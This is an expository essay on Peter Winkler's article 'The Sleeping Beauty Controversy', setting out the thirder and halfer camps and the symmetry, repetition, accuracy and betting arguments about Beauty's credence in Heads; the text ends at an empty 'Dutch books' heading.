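# Peter Winkler's "The Sleeping Beauty Controversy" and the case for one third

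## What is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and what does Winkler's article say about it?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in probability and philosophy about what a person should believe when she has lost track of time. The philosopher Adam Elga gave it its best-known form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Within two decades, there were about a hundred articles on the problem but no agreed answer. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), the mathematician Peter Winkler surveyed the dispute for other mathematicians and, with reservations, sided with those who answer one third.

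In Winkler's version, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and the experimenters flip a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her on Monday morning only. If it lands Tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday mornings. Each time, they don't tell her what day it is, they soon put her back to sleep, and she keeps no memory of having been awake. She knows these rules and agreed to them beforehand. When she wakes, what is the probability, from her perspective, that the coin landed Heads?

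One half seems obvious, since the coin is fair and she always knew she would be woken. One third can seem just as obvious, since she might be in any of three wakings and only one of them happens if the coin lands Heads.

### Credence and how it changes

The "probability" in the question is a credence, a degree of belief from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Winkler keeps the word "probability" because his readers are used to it, and he assumes it means the credence Beauty ought to have.

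Philosophers call the standard rule for updating credences conditionalization. When you learn E, your new credence in A should equal your old conditional probability of A given E, written P(A|E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight. Your credence that it shows a six is 1/6. A friend peeks and tells you, truthfully, that it shows at least a three, which had probability 2/3. Your new credence in a six should be 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4.

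Beauty's case is harder than the die because "today is Monday" is a self-locating belief, a belief about where or when one is, whereas nothing about the die depends on when you think about it. Even if Beauty knew the complete history of the experiment, including the result of the toss and the date of every waking, she still couldn't tell from it which waking she is in now. Elga suggests representing such beliefs with "centered" possible worlds, each a complete way things might be plus a marked person and time. Mathematicians usually base probability on Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms (no probability is negative, the whole space of possibilities has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up). Winkler notes that many philosophers accept those axioms but doubt that they can handle a sentence like "I am thirsty", whose truth depends on who says it and when.

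### The camps

People who answer 1/3 are called thirders, and people who answer 1/2 are called halfers. Halfers disagree about what Beauty should answer if the experimenters then tell her that it is Monday.

| Camp | Credence in Heads on waking | After hearing "it is Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Thirders | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfers | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double-halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Lewisian halfers, named after the philosopher David Lewis, give 1/2 to Heads-and-Monday on waking and 1/4 each to Tails-and-Monday and Tails-and-Tuesday. When they learn that it is Monday, they rule out Tails-and-Tuesday, and conditionalization raises the probability of Heads to 1/2 divided by 3/4, which is 2/3. Thirders begin with 1/3 on each of the three situations, so the same news leaves two equally likely possibilities and Heads rises to 1/2. Double-halfers give Heads 1/2 both on waking and after learning that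 it is Monday. If they also allow that it might be Tuesday when Beauty wakes, they can't get this result by ordinary conditionalization and have to explain why the rule fails here.

Winkler illustrates the differences with a story about a sleeping pill. In trials, half the subjects slept through the night, and the other half woke once during the night but didn't remember it in the morning. Alice takes the pill and wakes in the middle of the night, so she knows it has failed. Bob takes it and wakes in the morning. Thirders and double-halfers both leave his credence that the pill worked at 1/2, while Lewisians raise it. Charlie has blackout shades and wakes with no idea whether it is morning. For a thirder, his credence that the pill worked is 1/3 until he lifts the shades, when it rises to 1/2 if he sees the sun and drops to zero if it is dark. Seeing the sun is therefore good news for Charlie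 if he was hoping for a good night's sleep. For a double-halfer, seeing the sun gives him no evidence about the pill, which is odd, since seeing darkness would have shown that it had failed.

Two further camps reject the choice between the numbers. Objectors think the question is ill posed and has no correct answer. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius started out as one in 2002 and was a thirder by the following year. Dualists think either answer can be right, depending on how one takes the question. (There are also "lessers", who will commit themselves only to something below 1/2.)

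The puzzle columnist Pradeep Mutalik (2016) states the dualist view clearly in *Why Sleeping Beauty Is Lost in Time*. He imagines that the experimenters mount the coin on a plaque as it landed and lock it in a safe in Beauty's room. "The coin landed heads" can then refer to the act of tossing, for which he gives 1/2, or to the face the coin in the safe is showing now, for which he gives 1/3. Winkler doubts that most mathematicians would accept this, because the two events are equivalent and equivalent events have the same probability. His objection seems right if both numbers are meant as Beauty's credences at the same time. She knows that the coin in the safe shows Heads exactly when the toss landed Heads, so she can't consistently give the two events different probabilities. Mutalik's distinction is easier to defend if the 1/2 is the chance of Heads while the coin was in the air. But no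 thirder disputes that chance, and on this reading his answer to the question about Beauty's present belief is 1/3.

### Where the problem came from

The Sleeping Beauty problem grew out of a game theory paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, which studies people who forget what they once knew. Its main example is an absent-minded driver who must take the second exit to get home (worth 4). The first exit leads somewhere disastrous (worth 0), and staying on the road leads to a motel (worth 1). He can't tell the exits apart and won't remember having passed one. Before setting out, he sees that if he plans to exit, he will always take the first exit, so he decides to drive on. Then he reaches an exit. Given his plan, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, which makes leaving worth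 2 on average, so he wants to change his mind even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect.

To analyse such cases, Piccione and Rubinstein needed a rule for what the forgetful person should believe about his position. In their Example 5, two possible rules give different answers. Chance picks left or right with equal probability. Left leads to one decision point and right leads to two in a row, and the decision maker can't distinguish any of the three. The first rule matches belief to long-run frequency and gives each point 1/3. The second keeps 1/2 for each outcome of the chance move and divides it among the points that follow, so the left point gets 1/2 and each right point gets 1/4. These are the credences of the thirder and the Lewisian halfer respectively, published before philosophers began debating the problem. Piccione and Rubinstein used the first rule in the rest of their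 paper, but they found the second reasonable too and wrote that they had no "firm view" about which was right.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker named the problem. According to Elga, Stalnaker first learned of examples of this kind from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Elga took the case out of game theory and argued for 1/3 without appealing to bets. His larger aim was to show that a perfectly rational person could change her credence in Heads between Sunday and Monday without receiving new information, in his sense of the term, and without any lapse of reasoning. The theory of rational belief had no account of such a change. Lewis replied in 2001, defending a credence of 1/2 on waking and accepting that it rises to 2/3 when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Cian Dorr defended Elga's position against Lewis the next year, and many more papers followed.

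### Winkler's article

Winkler is a professor of mathematics and computer science at Dartmouth College. He works mainly on combinatorics and probability, and has also published collections of mathematical puzzles. His nine-page article appeared in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, an expository journal with a broad mathematical readership. He assumes that readers know probability theory but have not followed the philosophical debate.

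Winkler begins by quickly stating five arguments, without references. Two favour one half. The information argument is that Beauty already knew she would wake, so she learns nothing by waking and has no reason to move from 1/2. The reflection argument is that if she can foresee having credence 1/3 on Monday, she should already have it on Sunday, which is absurd. The other three favour one third. The repetition argument is that 100 runs of the experiment produce about 150 wakings, about 50 of them after Heads. The gambling argument is that if Beauty bets as a thirder at each waking, she comes out ahead over the whole experiment on a bet that a halfer would turn down. The symmetry argument is that the three possible situations are equally likely, which follows from comparing the two sides of the coin and the two days.

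After about a page of history, Winkler goes back over the five arguments in reverse. He starts with symmetry because to him it "looks a lot like a proof". He adds that in practice mathematicians ask more of a proof when its conclusion is hard to believe, so he works back towards the information argument, which he calls compelling, to see whether the consequences of answering 1/3 "can be made more comfortable". This order helps make one third persuasive, because by the time he returns to the information argument, the halfers' best, he is treating one third as the working answer and the argument as a difficulty to resolve. A halfer writing the same survey could start from information and try to explain away symmetry.

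Winkler's conclusions are more guarded than the pages before them. He writes that many people take 1/3 to be the straightforward answer, without saying there that it is the answer, and that the problem belongs to mathematics as well as philosophy to the extent that people agree on what is being asked. Some consequences of the 1/3 answer, he writes, are surprising at first but come to seem natural, "for some", on closer inspection. In particular, being conscious at a given moment "may" count as legitimate information even for someone who doesn't know the date or time. Kolmogorov's axioms, including their treatment of conditional probability, have held up "quite well", but there is still no comprehensive, universally accepted theory of credence and how to update it. He expects the controversy never to disappear altogether.

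Winkler was not dogmatic in person either. In *Sleeping Beauty and Other Probability Conundrums*, a seminar talk at Rutgers University that November, Winkler (2017) gave one argument for each answer and described both as persuasive. In the Simons Foundation's *The Math Puzzle That Spawned 100 Philosophy Papers*, the organisers of a later public lecture told the audience that they would have to decide for themselves.

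Some of this caution may come from Winkler's own history with the problem. In January 2016 the columnist who later proposed the coin in the safe called him "halfer Peter Winkler" in Quanta Magazine's *Solution* to the puzzle. According to the column, Winkler dismissed the details of the set-up (the amnesia and the number of wakings) as "a snare and a delusion". About a year and a half later, he treated those details as central in his article. He does not mention his earlier position there or explain why he left it. His acknowledgements thank several correspondents, "especially the very patient Mike Titelbaum", a philosopher who has argued for one third, but this does not by itself show that Titelbaum changed Winkler's mind.

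### Is one third the dominant view?

Winkler's one checkable claim about the state of opinion is that the thirder position "has emerged as the dominant view", which he says is how the evidence looks to him. He doesn't count papers as votes, because journals want new ideas and many of the papers attack the thirders. Instead he cites the tone of the debate, in which opponents of one third seem to see themselves as fighting an establishment, and a concession by the halfer Joel Pust that most people writing on the problem have argued for one third. Pust's remark is good evidence in that it goes against his own side, but it dates from 2008 and is a count of authors, the kind of evidence Winkler had just set aside.

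Later writers agree with Winkler that thirders are ahead, though not all of them reached that view independently. Marc Burock, who criticizes the thirders' arguments, grants in *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided* (2022) that thirders "appear to be leading these days", but he bases this partly on Winkler's own statement. Lennart Ackermans, who argues for one third, writes in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026) that most published positions are thirder, but he gives no tally.

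A tally of positions would be hard to make because sources classify the same papers differently. Ackermans lists Nick Bostrom's 2007 paper and a 2010 paper by Rachel Briggs as double-halfer works. Winkler describes Bostrom as holding that thirders and halfers are both wrong, and Briggs as holding that the answer depends on one's theory of rational choice, with one third for those who judge an act only by its effects.

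The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an online poll of academic philosophers, included a question about the credence in Sleeping Beauty. Of those who answered, 119 (27.7%) accepted or leaned towards one third, 80 (18.6%) accepted or leaned towards one half, and 229 (about 53%) gave some other reply. These figures exclude everyone who skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough, probably a large group, since the survey's optional questions typically reached about 1,100 people. They also don't cover mathematicians, and because respondents could choose to answer extra questions, the sample may lean towards people who like this sort of puzzle. Thirders had a clear lead of roughly three to two among philosophers who picked one of the two numbers, but "dominant" is a strong word for their view, since only a little more than a quarter of all those who answered favoured it.

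## Does the symmetry argument prove that the answer is one third?

Elga's argument compares the three situations Beauty might be in when she wakes, two at a time. Winkler writes it out in symbols, with H and T for the coin and M and U for Monday and Tuesday. Suppose the experimenters always tell her the day, and they now tell her that it is Monday. The coin is symmetric, so

P(H|M) = P(T|M).

Suppose instead that they always tell her how the coin landed, and they now say "Tails". The Monday and Tuesday wakings feel exactly alike, so

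P(M|T) = P(U|T).

Multiplying the first equation by P(M) and the second by P(T) gives

P(H and M) = P(T and M) = P(T and U).

Exactly one of these situations must hold, so each has probability 1/3. If the coin lands Heads, Beauty is awake only on Monday, so P(H) is also 1/3.

Nobody disputes the algebra. The second equation rests on what Elga calls a "highly restricted principle of indifference": two situations that feel the same, in worlds where all the same facts hold, deserve equal credence. Lewis accepted this principle, and so does Burock. Ruling out one half doesn't require it. Halpern (2004) points out in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* that once Heads-and-Monday is as likely as Tails-and-Monday, Heads can only have probability 1/2 if Tuesday has probability zero. The philosopher Patrick Hawley accepts that Tuesday gets no probability, and denies that Beauty should be uncertain of the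 day. His view implies that, after Tails, she wakes on Tuesday sure that it is Monday.

The first equation needs more support. Elga observes that the experimenters will wake Beauty on Monday whatever happens, so they could toss the coin on Sunday or wait until Monday night. He assumes that the timing makes no difference to her credence on waking, and supposes that they wait. If she then learns that it is Monday, she is thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and she should give Heads 1/2. Finally, he uses conditionalization to work backwards: what she would believe on learning that it is Monday is what she already believes conditional on its being Monday. Halfers can attack any of these steps. (The statistician Jessi Cisewski and colleagues attack another, that "it is Monday" and "it is Tuesday" are exclusive and exhaustive when Beauty wakes.)

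### Lewis and the untossed coin

Lewis kept conditionalization but rejected the claim that Heads has probability 1/2 once Beauty learns it is Monday. *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty* (Cozic, 2011) shows how much Lewis and Elga had in common. Elga starts from a probability of 1/2 after Beauty learns it is Monday and works backward. Lewis starts from 1/2 on Sunday and works forward, on the premise that waking brings no relevant evidence. For both of them, learning that it is Monday raises the probability of Heads by 1/6.

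Winkler finds Lewis's 2/3 hard to maintain because the experimenters can wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and any credence in Heads other than 1/2 seems wrong if Beauty knows that the toss hasn't happened. Lewis's answer was that learning that it's Monday gives her evidence about the future toss, so she no longer has to match her credence to the coin's chance. But, as Halpern notes, the calculation that leads to 2/3 starts from a credence of 1/2 on waking, so it can't be used to argue for that credence.

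The position looks worse with more wakings. If Tails led to N wakings instead of two, Lewis's way of dividing credence would give Heads a probability of N/(N + 1) once Beauty learned that it was the first day. With a million wakings, she would be almost certain that a fair coin not yet tossed would land Heads. This is consistent, but it is a lot to accept in order to keep the premise that waking is uninformative.

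### Charlie's shades

Winkler's sleeping-pill story makes trouble for both kinds of halfer. If Bob, who wakes in the morning, is a Lewisian, his credence that the pill worked goes up to 2/3. Yet everyone who takes the pill wakes in the morning, and in the trials it had worked for only half of them. (Winkler allows that some people might not accept the story as a rephrasing of the original problem.)

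Charlie's case is the problem for double-halfers. He can't tell whether it is morning until he raises his shades. The table gives his credence that the pill worked, assuming that a halfer Charlie, like a halfer Beauty, splits the other half of his credence equally between the two wakings that happen when the pill fails.

| Charlie's camp | Shades down | Sees sun | Sees darkness | Credence that he will see sun | Average of his later credences |
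|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Double-halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

The last column gives the average of Charlie's possible later credences, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to end up with each. For anyone who conditionalizes, this average equals his current credence. A double-halfer's credence can stay the same or fall to zero, but it can't rise. He knows this before he touches the shades, yet he doesn't lower his confidence in the pill.

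### Can double-halfers limit conditionalization?

Double-halfers agree with Elga about Monday and with Lewis about waking, so they have to reject conditionalization, the rule that connects the two. Cozic replaces it with imaging, a rule that Lewis had introduced in 1976 for another purpose. Conditionalization shares the probability of the excluded possibilities among all the remaining ones, in proportion to their existing probabilities, while imaging moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the remaining one most like it. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, the 1/4 on Tails-and-Tuesday goes entirely to Tails-and-Monday, which rises to 1/2, and Heads stays at 1/2.

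Imaging is suited to learning that a situation has changed, while conditionalization is for learning more about a situation that stays fixed. In Cozic's example, a basket holds an apple, a banana or both, and you give each possibility a probability of 1/3. If you learn that there is no banana in the basket, you should conclude by conditionalization that it holds just an apple. Suppose instead you learn that someone has removed the banana, if there was one. Imaging then correctly gives a probability of 1/3 that the basket is now empty.

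In an early version of the paper, Cozic concedes that his case "collapses" if "it is Monday" is news of the first kind, and that nothing changes between Beauty's waking and her hearing the day. He replies that the day did change between Sunday and her waking, and that "it is Monday" fills in the details of that change. He compares Beauty to someone who learns first that any banana in a basket has been removed, and later that any coconut has been removed too. Imaging seems right for both of those messages, but the comparison is weak. Removing a coconut turns a basket with a coconut into one without, which is why probability should move from the first possibility to the second. Nothing turns a Tuesday waking into a Monday waking, and Beauty only learns which of the two she was already in.

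Halpern distinguishes the probability of Heads given that it is Monday from the probability of Heads given that Beauty *learns* that it is Monday, which can differ. In the Monty Hall game show puzzle, for example, the fact that a goat is behind door three and the fact that the host chose to show you that goat have different implications for where the car is. Halpern models the experiment as a set of "runs", complete histories of what happens and what Beauty knows at each moment. Two runs, one for Heads and one for Tails, are enough for the basic story, but nobody tells her the day in either of them. To represent her learning it, he adds two more runs in which she knows on Monday that it is Monday. Her credence after the news then belongs to a different part of the model from her credence without it, so Elga can't simply infer one from the other.

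Winkler answers in a footnote that the distinction would matter if Beauty hadn't known in advance that she would learn the day. In Elga's argument, as Winkler states it, she does know this, so she hears "Monday" exactly when it is Monday. This removes the gap, found in the Monty Hall problem, between what is true and what one is told. A double-halfer can still decline to conditionalize, but Halpern's framework doesn't require the answer 1/2, since he gives two ways of extending it to people who have lost track of time, and one yields 1/2 and the other 1/3.

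Some double-halfers follow a more general policy, the Halfer Rule, which says that Beauty should change her beliefs about what the world is like only when she learns something about what the world is like, and never merely because she learns where she is in it. She always knew that there would be a Monday waking, so learning that it is Monday doesn't change her credence in Heads. Conitzer (2016) argues that the rule leads to credences nobody could reasonably hold. For example, suppose the experimenters wake Beauty on both days, with amnesia in between, and each day they toss a fresh coin and show it to her. If she sees Heads, she learns only one thing about the world, that at least one of the two coins lands Heads. That leaves three equally likely combinations, and the coins match in only one of them, so by the rule her credence that they match should be 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if she saw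 Tails. She would therefore know on Sunday that her credence would become 1/3 whatever she saw, even though the chance that the coins match is 1/2.

### Does the timing of the toss matter?

Burock accepts Elga's second equation but disputes the first. If the experimenters toss the coin on Monday night, then when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she also learns that the coin is still untossed. He thinks the 1/2 depends entirely on this second piece of information, so it is her credence in Heads given that it is Monday *and* the coin is untossed. Elga drops the extra condition, and Burock argues that without it the two equations can't be combined, since the probability of Tails-and-Tuesday is zero given an untossed coin.

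This objection fails as a criticism of the algebra. When the toss is on Monday night, Beauty's waking is on Monday if and only if the coin is untossed, so conditioning on both facts gives the same probabilities as conditioning on either one. Elga needs Monday and Tuesday to be equally likely given Tails, which Burock grants, but not given an untossed coin.

Burock's second defence is that "the coin will land Heads" and "the coin landed Heads" are different possibilities that one formula shouldn't mix. He imagines a red light that has a 50% chance of turning green if a coin lands Heads and stays red if it lands Tails. Before the toss, your credence in Heads given a red light is 1/2. If the light is still red afterwards, it is 1/3. Both numbers are right, but the first is conditional on the light being red before the toss and the second on it being red afterwards. Once we specify the time,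 we don't need two separate possibilities for Heads.

Burock's doubt is more serious if we apply it to Elga's assumption that a result for a Monday toss carries over to a Sunday toss. Winkler needs this assumption too, since in his version the experimenters flip the coin on Sunday. A halfer could reject it and answer 1/3 for the Monday toss and 1/2 for the Sunday toss. Burock, however, favours 1/2 for both, and he agrees that the two schedules produce the same pattern of wakings in the long run. It is hard to see why Beauty's answer should depend on when the toss happens if the timing doesn't affect when she wakes or what she experiences.

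### Four cases instead of three

Dorr and Arntzenius use symmetry to reach one third, without asking what Beauty should think on hearing that it is Monday. In Winkler's simplified version, the experimenters wake her on both days however the coin lands, but after Heads they tell her "Heads and Tuesday" fifteen minutes into the Tuesday waking. At first she has four possibilities, Heads or Tails on Monday or Tuesday, and by symmetry each has probability 1/4. If fifteen minutes pass in silence, she rules out Heads-and-Tuesday. The other three remain equally likely, and only one of them includes Heads, so Heads has probability 1/3. Winkler chose this argument over Elga's when he had to pick one persuasive argument for 1/3 for his Rutgers talk.

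Dorr's original version separates the cases with a weaker amnesia drug, which the experimenters use after Heads. Beauty's memories of Monday then return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. In Arntzenius's version, Beauty sleeps through Tuesday after Heads but dreams that she is waking up, and she can pinch herself to find out whether she is dreaming.

Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty*, agrees that the answer to Dorr's variant is 1/3 but denies that it carries over to the original problem. In the variant, Beauty's memories might have returned and told her that it was Heads and Tuesday, so she learns something when they don't. In the original, she would be asleep if it were Heads and Tuesday and could never discover it, so she learns nothing from the fact that it isn't. Burock extends the objection to Arntzenius's pinch, which also has two possible outcomes.

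Bradley is right that the cases differ, but he relies on the doubtful principle that you can't learn from something unless you could have learned the opposite. In Ackermans's counterexample, you know that it is June but not the date. Someone tosses a coin out of sight, and if it lands Heads on any day but June 1, you die instantly five seconds later. Five seconds pass and you are alive. You could never have learned that you were dead, yet you should now be nearly sure of Tails. Of the 60 equally likely combinations of date and toss, 31 leave you alive, and only one of those is Heads. If you instead moved all the probability of the fatal Heads cases to "Heads and June 1", as a Lewisian would have to do in the parallel case, you would still give Heads a probability of 1/2.

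Ackermans's main argument is a version of the four cases that Bradley's objection doesn't reach. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream, one in which she knows that she is dreaming, early on both mornings. She has it however the coin lands, and the experimenters wake her afterwards except on Tuesday after Heads. While she dreams, she has no evidence about the toss that she lacked on Sunday, so her credence in Heads is 1/2. But it might be Tuesday, so part of that 1/2 belongs to Heads-and-Tuesday, and Heads-and-Monday gets some number x smaller than 1/2. Then they wake her. This rules out Heads-and-Tuesday, and conditionalization gives

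P(H) = x / (x + 1/2),

which is less than 1/2 for any x below 1/2. If she also thinks the two days equally likely, and independent of the toss, x is 1/4 and the answer is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. As in the original, she never finds out that it is Heads and Tuesday, because in that case she just goes on sleeping.

An obvious objection is that adding the dream changes the problem too, because it gives Beauty an earlier state of mind in which she considered Heads-and-Tuesday possible. Ackermans replies that the dream contains no evidence about the coin, so anyone who thinks that rational belief depends only on evidence must give the same answer with or without it. Besides, a Beauty who never dreams can still work out what she would have believed if she had. The argument does require that Beauty forget her wakings however the coin lands, as she does in Winkler's version. If the experimenters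 erased her memory only after Tails, then in a Tuesday dream after Heads she would remember Monday and know what day it was.

A Lewisian who wants to treat the two cases differently therefore needs a theory on which rational belief depends on more than evidence. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz offered one in 2025. He holds that on Sunday Beauty should choose the policy for forming beliefs that will make her most accurate, averaged over the occasions when she uses it. This favours 1/2 in his version of the original problem and 1/3 in Dorr's and Arntzenius's variants. But Ackermans calculates that it gives 1/2 only if the amnesia follows Tails alone. If Beauty forgets Monday either way, as in Lewis's wording, it gives 1/3, and in Elga's wording it gives 3/7. Ackermans repairs the theory so that all three wordings give 1/2 when Beauty doesn't dream, but finds that the answer falls to about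 0.42 if she also cares about being accurate after she hears that it is Monday. Lewisians may still find a better theory. Ackermans doesn't claim to have refuted double-halfers, who don't need such a theory because they don't accept that Beauty should conditionalize on this kind of evidence.

### Why something that looks like a proof hasn't ended the dispute

Winkler says the argument looks like a proof, and jokes that formal proofs are like honest politicians, "much talked about but rarely seen". An informal proof needs closer checking when its conclusion is strange, and Halpern gives a case where it is. Suppose the coin has a 99% chance of landing Heads, and Beauty is woken once after Heads and 9,900 times after Tails. She falls asleep almost certain that the coin will land Heads. By Elga's reasoning, when she wakes, as she knew she would, she should be 99% sure that it landed Tails.

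Winkler reports that, as far as he can tell, every published attack on Elga has been "riposted", with the possible exception of the then brand-new paper by Cisewski and colleagues. But a riposte is not necessarily a refutation. Winkler answers Halpern in one sentence and mentions Cozic's proposal without answering it. His derivation uses a single P throughout, although his reason for P(H|M) = P(T|M) concerns what Beauty should believe after someone tells her the day. Kolmogorov's axioms constrain how her credences at one moment fit together, but they don't require her credence after hearing "Monday" to equal her earlier credence conditional on Monday. Double-halfers reject that step.

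## Do repeated trials and bets support one third?

If the experiment is run 100 times, Beauty wakes about 150 times, and only about 50 of those wakings follow Heads. Since she can't tell one waking from another, thirders conclude that her credence in Heads should be 1/3. This repetition argument doesn't require settling what she should think on hearing that it is Monday. Elga gave it too, and thought it applied equally to an experiment that happens only once.

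### Counting wakings or counting tosses

Halfers accept the figures but say we should count tosses, half of which land Heads, because asking Beauty twice after Tails doesn't affect the coin. Winkler responds by changing the question to how confident she is that it is Tuesday. A Lewisian halfer answers 1/4 and a thirder 1/3. Winkler finds it more natural to count wakings here, because this question is about the waking rather than the coin. About 50 of the 150 wakings, or 1/3, are on a Tuesday.

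Winkler says only that the halfers' reply "seems to lose some force" here, but a halfer can't accept a probability of 1/3 for Tuesday and still give Heads 1/2. Tails-and-Monday is as likely as Tuesday, so it would also have probability 1/3, leaving 1/3 for Heads. A halfer can instead keep Tuesday at 1/4, and there is a frequency that matches. Half of all runs have no Tuesday waking, and in the other half one of the two wakings is on Tuesday, so the share of Tuesday wakings in a run averages 1/4.

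Burock does the same kind of averaging for Heads. In a single run, the share of Beauty's wakings that follow Heads is either 1 or 0, so its expected value is 1/2. If she goes through two runs, with amnesia throughout, the expected share is 5/12, and for three runs it is 31/80. For n runs it is the sum, over every possible number k of Tails, of

P(k Tails) × (n − k) / (n + k),

which tends to 1/3 as n grows. Burock concludes that the repetition argument yields 1/3 only for an endless series, and that for one run it favours 1/2 or at best decides nothing.

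Thirders get 1/3 for any number of runs because they pool the wakings. If four Beauties each go through two runs, with tosses of Heads-Heads, Heads-Tails, Tails-Heads and Tails-Tails, they wake 12 times in total, and 4 of those wakings, or one third, follow Heads. Burock instead calculates the share of each Beauty's wakings that follow Heads (1, 1/3, 1/3 and 0) and averages the four shares, which gives 5/12. This average gives the Beauty with two Heads, who wakes twice, the same weight as the Beauty with two Tails, who wakes four times.

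Burock is right that 5/12 is the expected share, but that doesn't show that Beauty's credence should match it. Giving every series the same weight, however many wakings it contains, is already the halfer's way of counting. Thirders instead give every waking the same weight. The repetition argument shows what follows if Beauty should count wakings, but the 150 wakings are not a reason to think she should.

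Tarłowski (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and Markov Chains*, treats the wakings of an endlessly repeated experiment as a Markov chain, a sequence in which the odds for the next state depend only on the present one. The paper shows that each of Beauty's three situations makes up a third of the wakings in the long run. Because this happens wherever the chain starts, Tarłowski argues that the long-run share implies nothing about a single run. However, the model's starting odds (1/2 for each kind of Monday waking and zero for Tuesday) would suit only a Beauty who knew that she was waking for the first time.

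### Scoring her accuracy

The two ways of counting also give different results when applied to accuracy instead of frequency. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, ask which credence would make Beauty most accurate. They measure inaccuracy by squared error, so a credence of p in Heads has an error of (1 − p)² if the coin landed Heads and p² if it landed Tails. (Squared error never gives people a reason to state a credence they don't hold, but simpler penalties can.) After Tails she states her credence twice, and the two errors can be summed or averaged.

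| Credence in Heads | Expected error, summing over wakings | Expected error, averaging within each run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

If p is Beauty's credence in heads, summing her squared errors across wakings gives an expected error of ½(1 − p)² + p², which is smallest when p is 1/3. Averaging them gives ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is smallest when p is 1/2. Kierland and Monton think it is permissible to minimize either one. Someone who sums wants all of Beauty's opinions to be accurate. Someone who averages, as Schwarz does in defending one half, can say that she should care only about the opinion she has now, and that the average is her best guess at its error because she doesn't know which waking this is.

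That defence of averaging assumes the halfer's credences. The expected error of Beauty's present opinion depends on how likely she is to be in each waking, and averaging within runs gives the Heads waking twice the weight of either Tails waking. If she instead gives the three wakings equal credence, the expected error is smallest when her credence in Heads is 1/3. Averaging is also little help to Lewis. Once Beauty knows that it is Monday, each run has only one waking to score, so both methods give 1/2, whereas Lewis's answer was 2/3.

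### One question or two?

If both ways of counting are legitimate, perhaps halfers and thirders are answering different questions. Groisman, in *The end of Sleeping Beauty’s nightmare*, imagines a machine that tosses a fair coin many times. After each Heads it puts one green ball in a box, and after each Tails it puts in two red ones. On any toss, the probability that it puts in a green ball is 1/2, but the probability of drawing a green ball from the full box is 1/3. Groisman thinks that in Beauty's case, likewise, 1/2 is right for the coin "under setup of coin tossing" and 1/3 is right "under setup of wakening". Mutalik makes a similar distinction with his coin in the safe. But Mutalik thinks the wording leaves open which question the experimenters are asking, while Groisman thinks they are asking about waking, and so agrees with the thirders about what Beauty should answer.

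Winkler's point against Mutalik about equivalent events is also an objection to this comparison. Drawing a green ball from a box filled by 100 tosses is not equivalent to any particular toss landing Heads, so the two probabilities can differ. But in Beauty's single run, "this waking follows Heads" and "the coin landed Heads" are equivalent, so she needs the same credence in both.

The balls also don't show which credence that should be. If the machine tosses the coin only once and someone then draws a ball, the ball is green half the time. The 1/3 appears only when the balls from many tosses are mixed together, the step Burock questions. In Beauty's experiment nobody draws anything, because both wakings happen if the coin lands Tails.

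### Winkler's bet

Thirders hope that money will show which way of counting Beauty should use. In Winkler's version, the experimenters offer her the same bet at each waking: she loses $3 if the coin landed Heads and gains $2 if it landed Tails. A thirder values the bet at

1/3 × (−$3) + 2/3 × $2 = +$0.33

and accepts. With a credence of 1/2 the same sum comes to −$0.50, so a halfer refuses. But the thirder does better. Over a whole run, a Beauty who always accepts loses $3 after Heads and gains $4 after Tails, an average profit of 50 cents.

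Halfers can agree that accepting the bet is the better plan. Winkler concedes that Beauty can work out the best strategy for the whole experiment whatever her credences are. But he argues that her credences "ought to be reliable guides", and that the halfer's credences lead her to turn down a profitable bet.

A halfer can still justify accepting the bet, though. She can reason that if the coin landed Tails, she faces this choice twice in the same state of mind and will almost certainly choose the same way both times. Accepting now is therefore evidence that she accepts on the other day too, so she can expect to gain $4 if the coin landed Tails. That makes the bet worth 1/2 × (−$3) + 1/2 × $4, or +$0.50.

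This halfer follows evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one performs it, including what the act indicates about one's other choices. Causal decision theory judges an act only by its effects, and accepting today doesn't cause Beauty to accept on the other day. Winkler illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins. Each twin does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the twins have always made the same choices, a twin who follows evidential decision theory keeps quiet, expecting his brother to do the same, while one who follows causal decision theory betrays his brother.

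Evidential reasoning solves the halfer's betting problem but leads the thirder to accept a losing bet. If the gain at each waking after Tails drops from $2 to $1, a Beauty who always accepts loses $3 after Heads and gains only $2 in total after Tails. An evidential thirder still accepts, because she counts both Tails wakings once when she gives Tails a credence of 2/3 and again when she calculates her possible winnings.

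| Beauty | Value she puts on the $2 bet | Value she puts on the $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | +$0.33 | −$0.33 |
| Evidential halfer | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Causal halfer | −$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Evidential thirder | +$1.67 | +$0.33 |
| Actual average per run | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer always accept the same bets, because the thirder values each bet at two thirds of what the halfer does. The thirder counts the second Tails waking in her credence, while the halfer counts it in her winnings.

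### Dutch books

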